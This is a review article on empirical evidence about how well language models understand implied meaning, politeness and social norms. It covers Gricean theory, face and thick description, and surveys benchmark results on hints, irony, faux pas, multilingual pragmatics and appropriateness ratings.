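# How well language models grasp implied meaning, politeness and social norms: the empirical evidence

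## Implied meaning, politeness, norms, and what thick understanding would require

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Much of what people ask of these systems depends on unstated social knowledge, such as knowing that a remark was a hint or that a joke people enjoyed at the pub would be inappropriate at a wake. Over the past few years, researchers have built many tests of whether models have this knowledge. The tests use concepts from older work on how people talk to and treat one another, and much of the disagreement about the results is over what those concepts require.

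### Implied meaning

An implicature is a meaning the speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer infers from the words and the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* opens with an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work. Alan now knows that she isn't going, although she never said so.

The term comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who tried to explain in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how hearers make the inference. He observed that talk is normally a joint effort in which speakers follow what he called the Cooperative Principle: they contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided the maxims under this principle into four groups. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs (Quantity), be truthful and have adequate evidence (Quality),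 be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner).

Alan can apply this reasoning to Barb's reply, which literally mentions only work and not the party. He has no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, and her reply is relevant only if she thinks work will keep her away. She knows he can see this and does nothing to stop him from thinking it, so she means that she is not coming. This inference depends on knowing that going to Paul's party is not itself work, since the same four words would mean yes if Barb were the caterer.

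People rarely go through these steps consciously, and Grice did not claim they do. He required only that such an argument could replace the intuition. He also allowed that the argument may support more than one answer. In another of his examples, one man asks another how a friend is doing in his new job at a bank, and the other replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The reply might mean that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous. A test with a single correct option excludes other interpretations that a real conversation can leave open.

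Implicatures are cancellable, which means that an implied meaning can fail to hold, or the speaker can withdraw it, while the literal meaning stands. Barb could have added "But I might be able to leave early", withdrawing the implied refusal without contradicting herself. If Alan had instead asked what she was doing today, "I have to work" would have implied nothing about a party. Some implicatures depend less on context. "Some athletes smoke" commonly suggests that not all do, yet a speaker can add "Indeed, all do". A tester can therefore hold the words constant, change the context, and see whether the interpretation changes with it.

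In irony, the speaker does not mean the literal content. Grice imagined a man whose close friend has passed one of his secrets to a business rival. The man says "X is a fine friend" to people who know what happened. They can see that he doesn't believe it, and he knows that they can. Unless the remark is pointless, he must mean some related claim, and the most obvious one is the opposite. This inference depends on shared knowledge, because an audience that had not heard about the betrayal would take the remark as a sincere compliment.

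Indirect requests work differently, because the speaker means both the literal content and something else. They are a type of indirect speech act, in which a speaker performs one kind of act, such as a request, by performing another, such as a statement or a question. Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, gave the example "I want you to do it", which states the speaker's wish but is mainly a request. "Can you pass the salt?" asks about the hearer's ability, and a request to pass the salt makes sense only if the hearer is able to do so. A guest who answers "yes" without passing the salt has understood the literal question but not the request.

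### Face and politeness

Barb gave a reason instead of saying no, and left Alan to infer the refusal. This has to do with what the sociologist Erving Goffman called face. In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1967) defined it as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the stance others take him to have adopted in an encounter. Put simply, it is the self-image a person wants others to respect. People defend their own face and also make an effort to protect other people's. Goffman noted that street salesmen exploit this, since a reluctant customer may buy just to spare the salesman the embarrassment of a failed pitch. He also noted that the resulting mutual acceptance is often a "working" one, in which people outwardly agree with judgments they do not share.

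Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) builds a general theory on this idea from a close study of Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English. It distinguishes positive face, the wish to be approved of, from negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. Criticism threatens positive face, and a request usually threatens negative face.

Speakers have four broad ways to handle such a threat. Someone who needs a neighbour's ladder can ask baldly, "Lend me your ladder." Positive politeness builds rapport through compliments or a show of interest, as in "You always have the best tools, can I grab your ladder?" Negative politeness lessens the imposition with hedges and indirectness, as in "I'm sorry to bother you, but could I possibly borrow your ladder for an hour?" Finally, the speaker can go off record by remarking that the gutters are blocked and too high to reach. The request is then an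 implicature, and it is polite because it can be cancelled. If the neighbour looks unwilling, the speaker can deny having asked for anything.

Which of these fits depends on the power one person has over the other, the social distance between them and the size of the request, according to the theory summarised in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a paper on language-model agents in social games. Computational studies have often detected politeness by its verbal markers, such as hedges and deferential phrases, which can easily miss this dependence. For example, a long apology to one's sister before asking for the butter has plenty of these markers, but she will probably hear sarcasm.

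Politeness can also conflict with truthfulness. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) illustrates positive politeness with sentences such as "That's the best presentation I've ever seen!", which it classes as exaggerated approval. Grice's maxim of Quality forbids speakers to say what they believe is false. Most listeners would discount the superlative and accept the kindness. Part of the skill is knowing how far to discount such praise, and when the presenter needs to hear about a mistake in the slides.

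### Social norms

Politeness is one part of social norms, which are shared, mostly unwritten expectations about which behaviour is acceptable in which situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts as norms both the rules against theft and promise-breaking and the rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has compared norms to a grammar, because they determine what is acceptable in a group although nobody designed them.

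The definition pairs a behaviour with a situation because judging whether the behaviour is appropriate requires both. Laughing is appropriate at a party and out of place at a funeral, and the reverse is true of crying. Neither ranking behaviours from good to bad nor ranking situations from relaxed to strict could produce all four judgements. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) gives the simpler example of listening to music on headphones, which is fine on a walk down the street and wrong at a funeral.

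Researchers usually measure such norms with appropriateness ratings, in which people score how acceptable a behaviour is in a given situation. These ratings capture what people think one ought to do, but not how often people do it, what happens to those who break the rule, or why the rule exists. Kissing in a job interview and laughing out loud in a library might get the same low rating, but according to the John Templeton Foundation's *We're Getting More Tolerant*, the first raises concerns about vulgarity and the second about inconsiderateness.

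### Where "thick" comes from

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle asked readers to picture two boys whose right eyelids close for a moment. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy might be mocking the winker, and a fourth practising his wink in front of a mirror. A camera would record much the same movement each time. A thin description covers only that movement, while a thick description includes the intention and purpose that make it a wink, a parody or a rehearsal. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz adapted the idea for the study of cultures and emphasised what an act signifies in a particular community, since a wink works as a signal only among people who share the code.

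*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) gives two more recent examples. A thumbs-up signals approval in Western countries but can be an insult in parts of the Middle East and Africa. Someone who valued a Super Bowl trophy by how much soup it holds would miss most of what it is. The paper treats numbers as the standard form of thin description, but accepts that thickness comes in degrees and that several measures together can capture some of it. On this view, a single appropriateness rating is a thin description of something thick. It can still be evidence about a model, as long as nobody mistakes it for the understanding itself.

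The word "thick" has a second source in moral philosophy. Bernard Williams, who seems to have borrowed it from Ryle and Geertz, applied it in 1985 to concepts such as cruel, tactful and selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts these with thin concepts like good and wrong. Calling an act wrong does little more than condemn it, while calling it selfish normally condemns it and also conveys that the person put himself ahead of others. Everyday words about norms, such as "rude", "vulgar" and "inconsiderate", are thick in this sense. Thick concepts differ from thick descriptions, which need not evaluate anything, but both depend on a culture. "Lewd", for example, has a use only within a certain sexual morality.

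John McDowell, another philosopher, argued that people cannot master such concepts without entering into the evaluative outlook of the community that uses them, and Williams took up the argument. He thought an outsider who could not do this, even in imagination, might memorise the community's past verdicts but could not extend the concept to new cases or notice his own mistakes. On his view, "rude" cannot be separated into a neutral description and a negative attitude, because someone could then learn the description alone and sort acts exactly as competent speakers do, with no idea of what anyone has against rudeness. Entering into an outlook does not require sharing it, so an atheist can learn to use "blasphemous" correctly.

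Philippa Foot had proposed such a neutral description, on which an act is rude if it causes offence by indicating lack of respect. The definition is good, but anyone applying it still has the difficulty of recognising disrespect, and how offensive a remark must be to count as rude may vary with context. A more serious reply grants that the meaning of "rude" contains no neutral formula, but holds that rude acts might still share a neutral pattern, just as water is H2O even though people used the word for centuries without knowing that. If there is such a pattern, an outsider could learn it and classify acts as insiders do. McDowell's defenders have to say that no such pattern exists, and that the acts resemble one another only to someone who sees what is objectionable in them.

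This question is central for language models, which have access to an enormous number of insiders' verdicts. If the defenders are right, a model that keeps judging unfamiliar cases correctly must be tracking the evaluative outlook in some way, though on the reply's account it may only have found the pattern. Thick understanding here means grasping what an utterance or act means to the participants, including its point, its setting and how it is valued. Whether text alone can convey all this is disputed.

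### The rival explanation

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each attempt to make the right continuation more probable. In the second, developers train it on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and gives it a courteous manner. When a person types a prompt, the model continues the text one fragment at a time, often with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Testers put the test case in the prompt, and their wording can change the score.

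Because of this training, any good result might come from surface pattern matching, which means producing the expected answer from regularities in wording without tracking what makes it right. Novels, advice columns and etiquette guides contain many examples of people declining invitations by mentioning work, and they often explain what was meant. The words "funeral" and "laughed" appear together near words of disapproval. A system that had learned enough of these patterns could pass many tests without understanding refusal or grief.

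The account deserves to be taken seriously, and it doesn't disparage the models, since people also rely on habit. Some philosophers of language argue that many implicatures are customary practices that speakers learn much as they learn vocabulary. The account can be tested because it predicts failure specifically where the familiar wording doesn't lead to the right answer.

### Five signs of competence

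An observer can check the five criteria for thick understanding used here without deciding whether a model has experiences. They are a working set drawn from the ideas above, and no single author proposed them together.

1. The model reads the same words differently in different settings. Barb's reply is a refusal from a guest and an acceptance from the caterer, and a system that had merely tied the phrase to refusal would get the caterer wrong.
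2. It handles new cases and exceptions. Laughter at a funeral is welcome when the dead man's brother is telling a story about his terrible driving. This is McDowell's demand in practical form.
3. It gives the reasons that count. "Libraries are quiet places" hardly explains what is wrong with laughing in one, whereas the disturbance to readers does. Models have read plenty of reasons too, so the better check is whether the verdict softens once the library is empty.
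4. It tells societies apart, and knows for instance where a thumbs-up offends. A store of national stereotypes could imitate this for a while.
5. It acts on the judgment. A model may state, when asked, that a customer deserves an apology, and then draft the letter without one.

Pattern matching could produce any one of these in favourable conditions, but it is less likely to produce all five on material unlike anything in the training text. Even success on all five would not fully settle whether a model is reasoning about a case or imitating such reasoning, which is the facsimile problem.

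### Reading a score

A percentage score means little unless the reader knows what guessing would score. Random guessing averages 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four. A score of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score with two options, and nearly half of the way with four. Guessing can also beat these levels when one answer is more common than the others. If "inappropriate" is the right answer to 70% of the items, a program that always gives that answer scores 70%.

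The other reference point is the human baseline, the score of people on the same or a similar task. It is seldom 100%, because people miss hints and disagree about manners, and some test items are badly written. A model that scores 85% is doing poorly if people score 98%, but about as well as can be expected if they score 86%. It also matters who the people were, since students in one country are a fair standard for that country's etiquette but a doubtful one for etiquette elsewhere. The model version matters too, because developers replace their systems every few months and a score applies only to the version tested.

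## Tests with fixed answers: implicature, irony, hints and faux pas

The most direct way to test whether a model understands an implied meaning is to ask it a question with a known answer, and much of the evidence comes from such tests. Scores have risen steeply since 2022, and the mistakes have partly changed. Early models tended to take remarks too literally, while some later ones read too much into them.

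### Hints that mean yes or no

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, used exchanges much like Alan and Barb's. In one, Juan turns down a party invitation by saying that he has to work. They gave each model every exchange twice, once ending in "which means no" and once in "which means yes", and counted the item as correct if the model gave the right ending the higher probability. The test had 600 exchanges, each in six wordings. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

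Models that had only learned to predict text did little better than guessing. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored 57.7%, or 68.7% after seeing five solved examples. OpenAI's later models, which had also learned to follow instructions, scored between 70% and 73% without examples. GPT-4, added to the study in 2023, scored 81.8%. It scored 86.5%, about the same as people, when the examples showed it how to write out its reasoning before answering. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is one. GPT-4 usually got this right only when it wrote out its reasoning first.

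The kind of instruction training seemed to matter. Some developers write one instruction for a whole set of training examples, and others write a new one for each example. Only models trained the second way did well. The clearest evidence comes from a Cohere model tested with and without this training. Given five solved examples, it scored 65.1% without the training and 75.4% with it. The explanation is less certain for OpenAI's models, because the company has not published how it trained them.

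Two findings suggest that instruction training may bring out an ability to take hints that models have already learned, rather than teach it. When Ruis and colleagues replaced the answers in the solved examples with random ones, the two models they tried did no worse, so the examples had mostly helped by showing the format. *PUB* (2024), a larger collection of tests of implied meaning, found that the advantage of instruction-trained models shrank as models got larger, until the largest models without instruction training did about as well, though people still outscored all of them.

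The test includes implicatures that need little context, such as "Some" in reply to "You know all these people?", and others that need a lot. For example, "I've gotta get up early" turns down a nightcap only if the listener knows that late drinking and early rising don't go together. People found this second type harder, and GPT-4 did markedly worse on it. GPT-4's lead over Cohere's model came mostly from the first type. The two models were about equal on the second, although the researchers had labelled only 94 items of that type.

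### Wrong answers that say something

A yes-or-no test shows that a model failed but not how. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, therefore used multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option represents a different mistake. In one item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The right answer is that he doesn't want to listen to their arguments. The literal option is that he enjoys the fighting. Another option links "pleasant" to the air conditioning, and in the last he remembers his wife's birthday.

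The study compared seven models with 374 people on seven tasks: irony, white lies, indirect requests, metaphors, replies that flout Grice's maxims, jokes with a missing punchline, and pairs of sentences that may or may not belong together. The smallest models performed at chance. The best two, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's Flan-T5 XL, both from 2022, beat chance on every task and came close to human performance on some. Models did worst on jokes, irony and flouted maxims. Given five possible punchlines, text-davinci-002 chose the right one 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

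When the better models answered wrongly, they mostly chose the literal option, as people also tended to do. The models had evidently understood the sentence but missed why the speaker said it, which is a less serious error than choosing an option because it shares a word with the text.

To find out what information the models were using, Hu and colleagues removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. Irony scores fell the most for both people and models, as expected if "so pleasant" is ironic because of the situation. Scores on indirect requests fell less, probably because "I am getting cold" is a request in most settings.

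Their other check was to shuffle the sentences of each story and, in another version, the words. The models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. A model that can answer when the story's words are scrambled isn't relying much on who did what to whom. The researchers didn't give the shuffled stories to people, so there is no human baseline, but this is fairly good evidence of surface pattern matching in the models of 2022.

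Hu and colleagues did not claim to know how the models chose their answers, and the scores fit two explanations. The models may have picked up on low-level cues in the wording, without anything like a grasp of other minds. Or they may have formed rough representations of what characters believe and want, since those help in predicting text about people.

### Did Lisa know about the curtains?

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave models established tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people think and want. These included tests of irony, hints and faux pas. The models wrote their own replies, which the researchers marked by the rules used for people. The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, that autumn. Each model took each test 15 times, and about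 50 people took each test.

GPT-4 did better than people on irony and hints, though both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The other two models did worse than people on irony. To check whether the models had memorised published items, the researchers wrote new ones with the same logic for every test except irony, whose items were not public. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items.

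The faux pas test was the exception. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked what Lisa knew, it tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story. GPT-3.5 got nearly every item wrong, while LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three, beat the human participants with an almost perfect score.

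GPT-4's answer is strictly true, because the story never mentions what Lisa knew. People infer this by assuming that a best friend wouldn't knowingly insult something Jill had just bought. The test checks for that assumption, so an answer that uses only the stated facts fails.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might generate the right explanation along with others but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely explanation but avoid committing to it. To distinguish between these, they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. A model that couldn't make the inference should still fail, and one that couldn't rank the explanations should call them equally plausible. GPT-4 got every item right, and GPT-3.5 also improved a great deal.

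Every story contained a faux pas, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would also get a perfect score. To check for this, the researchers wrote six new stories in three versions each. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version, that the speaker did know in another, and neither in the third. They gave these stories to the models and to 900 people.

GPT-4's answers changed with the story, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the remark implied that the speaker knew or implied nothing, and it answered in every case that someone had said something they shouldn't have. Its excellent score on the original test had misleadingly placed it above GPT-4. That score came largely from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know, which happened to match the answer key.

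So the evidence suggests that GPT-4 was more likely reluctant to commit to an answer than unable to work it out. In the neutral stories, it said it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 answers, while people said so in 28 of 303. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against making things up may have caused this caution, which is plausible but untested. Such caution suits a reference book, but it makes GPT-4 less useful to someone like Jill, who would benefit from hearing that Lisa probably meant no harm.

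### The same question in different contexts

The three versions of the faux pas story differed in the remark. A stricter test of whether a model takes the situation into account is to keep the words identical and change only the context. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) did this with 300 everyday questions.

One of them is "Don't you feel cold?" In the item, a timid house guest says this to a host who is sitting beside an open, draughty window. The model has to choose what the guest most likely implies from five options:

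- You should put on a jacket.
- That was a cruel thing to do.
- Please close the window.
- I'm offering to turn on the heater.
- I would like to know whether you feel cold.

The guest is probably the one who is cold. Telling a host what to do in his own home would be an imposition, and a timid person is especially likely to ask about the host's comfort instead. The third option fits best because the host is next to the window and can easily shut it. Each of the other options would fit a different scene. For example, a father saying the same words to a child leaving the house in a T-shirt would be suggesting a jacket, and "cold" can also mean heartless. Because the question is the same in every scene, a model can't succeed by always giving it the same meaning. Guessing scores 20%.

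Arai and Ren selected 30 questions by hand and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, expand them to 300. GPT-4o also wrote the scenes and the implied meanings, working from a list of 23 intentions such as scolding, offering or apologising. Each item then went to five human annotators, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them chose the same option. That left 819 items. From these they picked 400 hard ones for the main comparison, on which twelve models from five families scored as follows when they simply had to choose an answer:

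| Model | Accuracy on the 400 hard items |
|---|---|
| People | 0.88 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.45 |

Arai and Ren estimate that differences of one or two points between models are not meaningful here. Asking for a written explanation made little difference to most models. In the paper's introduction, GPT-4o is the best model, with 76% against 89% for people, also on a "challenging" subset. In the table, however, GPT-4o scores 62% and o3 leads, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The table is the safer source because it reports every model over three runs.

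The 21-point gap between people and the best model was measured on items chosen to be hard for models. Arai and Ren selected them partly because models and annotators disagreed about them, or because the annotators had rejected the meaning GPT-4o intended. The annotators' choice matched GPT-4o's intended meaning on only 27% of the hard items, compared with 94% of the rest, so a model that interprets scenes the way GPT-4o does was bound to do badly on the hard set. On all 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

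The human score is also somewhat inflated. The paper's wording suggests that it is the average of the same annotators whose agreement decided which items stayed in. If so, it could hardly have fallen much below 80%. People probably do read these scenes better than the models tested, but the 21-point gap doesn't measure how much better they are in ordinary conversation.

The wrong answers are more informative than the gap, and Arai and Ren describe two recurring types. In the first, the model wrongly assumes bad intent. In one example, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because of the word "confidently".

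The second type is fixation on a detail. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn down the volume. The model chose the answer that the parent was apologizing for not having considered the child's love of music. The sheepish look makes an apology conceivable, but hardly anyone would take it as the main point of the question.

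In both mistakes, the models read more into the words than people did, whereas the 2022 models stopped at the literal meaning. That may be a real change, but Arai and Ren's choice of items exaggerates it, since many are scenes for which GPT-4o had written an implication that people found too strong. The annotators were also mostly Americans, and how charitably people interpret an older sibling's offer may well depend on where they grew up.

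### Slovene, Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam

All the tests described so far were in English. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, built two for Slovene, which has far less text for models to learn from. One adapts the irony, metaphor and joke items from the collection Hu and colleagues used. The other adapts a test, first written in Korean, that asks what a speaker means by a remark that may flout one of Grice's maxims.

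Much of the work was translating the items. In the English original, a mother says her son's new girlfriend is "100% polyester", meaning she isn't genuine. The phrase doesn't work in Slovene, so the mother instead uses an idiom about playing blind mice. A joke about a dead French mime who "went quietly" became one about two sacked clowns who left "without a circus", which in Slovene can also mean without a fuss. Brglez and Vintar found that machine translation produces unsuitable items for this kind of language, and that even the English version of the Korean test was sometimes hard to follow.

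GPT-5, tested in 2025, scored 99% on the first test and got every joke right. Three years earlier, text-davinci-002 scored 55% on the English jokes, although the items were not the same. On the maxims test, GPT-5 scored 81% with Slovene instructions and 82% with English ones, compared with an average of about 85% for people. Smaller open models scored between 43% and 79%.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the test rather than the models. People got only about two thirds of the items right on the maxim of Manner, which concerns odd or roundabout wording, and GPT-5 did equally well. In one item on the maxim of Quantity, a woman back from a forest holiday is asked how it was and says, "It was so green." One answer option is that the holiday disappointed her, but she might also just have liked the trees. Quantity items showed the clearest difference, with people scoring over 80% and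 GPT-5 between 66% and 69%.

These scores don't prove that GPT-5 has mastered Slovene conversation, because many adapted items still resemble their English originals, which it may have seen in training. Brglez and Vintar point out that it might be relying on English to solve them, and they recommend building such tests from native material.

For *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam write 578 items from scratch, many of them based on local conventions. A Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try") is politely declining, but models interpreted this as a plan to attend. A Punjabi elder who tells a young relative that he looks thin is showing concern, but models interpreted the remark as mockery. In another item, an aunt sarcastically greeted a latecomer by announcing that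 the VIP had arrived and the programme could begin, and all five models interpreted this as a warm welcome.

The five were open models of various sizes, such as Llama-3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, and didn't include the strongest commercial systems. Gemma did best on multiple choice, scoring 86%. In the items where one option was clearly the literal reading, the models chose it in 59.1% of their wrong answers, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The tendency toward literal readings seen in 2022 therefore persisted in September 2026, at least in these models and languages.

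Singh and colleagues also tested models without giving them a list of interpretations to choose from. The model receives a remark and a claim, and labels the claim as following from the remark, contradicting it, or neither. For example, a teacher tells Rahul that he has conquered a fort by passing his exam, a common Hindi exaggeration, and the claim might be that he won an actual fort. Scores were lower than with the list in all 20 combinations of model and language. Gemma's score fell to 43%, and the best average was 46%.

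Since 57.5% of the items were contradictions, a program that always answered "contradiction" would have scored higher than every model. In more than half of the contradictions, the models answered that the claim followed, which fits a literal reading. Some of these errors may come from the labels, since "he won a fort" is arguably neither implied nor contradicted. The paper gives no human score on these items, so we can't tell how far the models are from native speakers.

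### Guessing a point on a scale

Implied meaning is often a matter of degree, which right and wrong options can't capture. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) uses a party game to measure it. One player sees a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a clue to help the other guess the number. The clue for 70 on the hot-to-cold scale was "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. The clue for 20 on the scale from messy to clean food was "Big Mac", and they guessed 25.

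The researchers collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 such problems and gave the same clues to a range of models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The largest models came about as close to the target as people did. The best model in each family generally had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. Small models did worse.

This is good evidence that large models know roughly how people grade things, over a wide range of topics and without options to choose from. The game involves little social judgement, though, because nobody in it is being tactful or sarcastic. The models' guesses also varied less than people's, which is partly to be expected when one system answers repeatedly and 40 people answer once each. But a listener who is too sure what "early winter" means will be slow to notice when a speaker, such as someone from Finland,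 means something different by it.

### Are people really that good?

Every comparison so far depends on the human baseline, which testers can get wrong. In 2024, Dentella and colleagues reported that people clearly outperformed models at understanding simple statements, with human accuracy at about 90%. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, reexamined the same items and disputed both the human and the model results.

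A typical item consists of statements, partly in the passive voice, that Cleo kissed Alice, that Mary kissed Alice, and that Mary kissed both Cleo and Alice, followed by the question, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is no. Rakshit and colleagues tested 120 new participants on such questions. Those who could look back at the statements scored 85.2%, and those who couldn't scored 73.0%. The earlier figure also included two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red.

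The models had done better than the 2024 study reported. New judges reviewed 840 of the longer answers that models had written for it. By a strong majority, they accepted 191 that the original coders had marked wrong and rejected 54 that the coders had marked right. One of the answers marked wrong had correctly said that Andrew was laughed at. Two newer models, o1-mini (2024) and GPT-5, did better than even the people who could reread.

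The reply's weakest claim is that people who can't reread are the fairest comparison, because the models had access to the whole text throughout. When people were allowed to reread, they still outperformed all six of the older models, as Dentella and colleagues had found. Newer models no longer show this deficit.

However, neither side's scores are a good measure of how well implied meaning is understood, because the puzzles penalise inferring it. People usually assume that kisses and hugs are returned, and 40% of the items asked about actions of this kind. Anyone who assumed that Mary got a kiss back was marked wrong, although other tests reward this kind of inference. People made more errors on these items, and so did the weaker models.

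### What multiple choice can and cannot show

Fixed options do have advantages. A tester can put the same words in two scenes and see whether the answer changes, which is the first sign of competence listed earlier. A wrong choice shows what kind of mistake the model made. People can take the same test, and no one has to judge the quality of a free reply.

The main weakness of these tests is that the options include the correct interpretation. The host by the draughty window has to work out for himself that his guest wants it shut, whereas a model only has to recognise that idea in a list of five. The Indian-language scores fell when the list of interpretations was removed, which suggests that the list helps, though the change in format may explain part of the drop. Arai and Ren accept that choosing an interpretation is only a stand-in for responding well in conversation.

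Fixed-answer tests also need one correct answer per item, but what a speaker implies in conversation is often open to interpretation. Ruis and colleagues give the example of someone who asks to borrow a stapler and hears "Here's the key to my office." The reply implies that the person asking may use the stapler, that it is in the office and that the office is locked, and no single yes-or-no question covers all three. Test designers usually drop items on which people disagree, as Arai and Ren did when fewer than four of five annotators chose the same option. This makes the scoring fair but removes the situations in which a good listener would notice the ambiguity and ask about it.

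Choosing the right interpretation in a test also doesn't show that a model would use it when replying. Text-davinci-002 got about seven in ten of Ruis and colleagues' yes-or-no implicatures right. But when they asked it, "Have you seen my phone?", it wrote, "Yes, I have seen your phone", whereas a person would have said where it was.

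## Predicting what people in one society find appropriate

Fixed-answer tests usually leave out items on which people disagree. For social norms, that would exclude a great deal. People differ, for example, over how bad it is to take a phone call on a bus, and few think it simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore collect appropriateness ratings from many people and check how close a model comes to the average. In 2025, four models came closer to the average rating than almost any individual did, which is a real achievement, though less impressive than it sounds.

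### 555 everyday scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 37 behaviours, such as reading, laughing, flirting and belching, in each of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church, a job interview and one's own room. Some of the 555 resulting scenarios are ordinary, such as eating at a family dinner, and some are odd, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings.

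The models had a different task, which was to imagine that a number of Americans had rated each scenario and to estimate the average rating to two decimals, without explaining it. The researchers put each scenario to each model five times and averaged the answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in May 2025. In August 2025 they tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

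GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages (R² = 0.89). Strimling and colleagues also calculated how far each participant's ratings were, on average, from the group's. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by an average of 0.68 points, a smaller error than any of the 555 participants had.

| Model | Average error in points | People it beat, decimals allowed | People it beat, whole numbers only |
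|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract makes the gap between GPT-4.5, at 100%, and the other three models, at 98.7%, 97.8% and 96.0%, look slightly larger than it is. GPT-4.5's figure is based on answers that could include decimals, while the others are based on answers rounded to whole numbers, the only kind people could give.

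GPT-5, the newest model, had the highest R² (0.91), so its estimates followed the differences between scenarios most closely, but GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the actual ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest R² (0.82), and its answers clustered around a few values such as 4.25 and 7.85.

A model could probably get quite a high R² by ranking behaviours and situations separately, because fighting is unacceptable almost everywhere and people can do most things in their own rooms. It would miss cases like laughter at a funeral, where a behaviour that is usually acceptable is wrong for the situation. Strimling and colleagues report one R² for all 555 scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the models' success comes from getting such cases right.

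### Reading in church, mumbling at the movies

The table gives the average human rating and each model's estimate for seven of the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5 made its largest errors.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
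| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 7.77 | 5.69 | 7.85 | 6.52 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |

GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated almost five points too low. The other three models came close to the human rating, so the error was specific to GPT-4.5 and not a limit on what models can learn from text.

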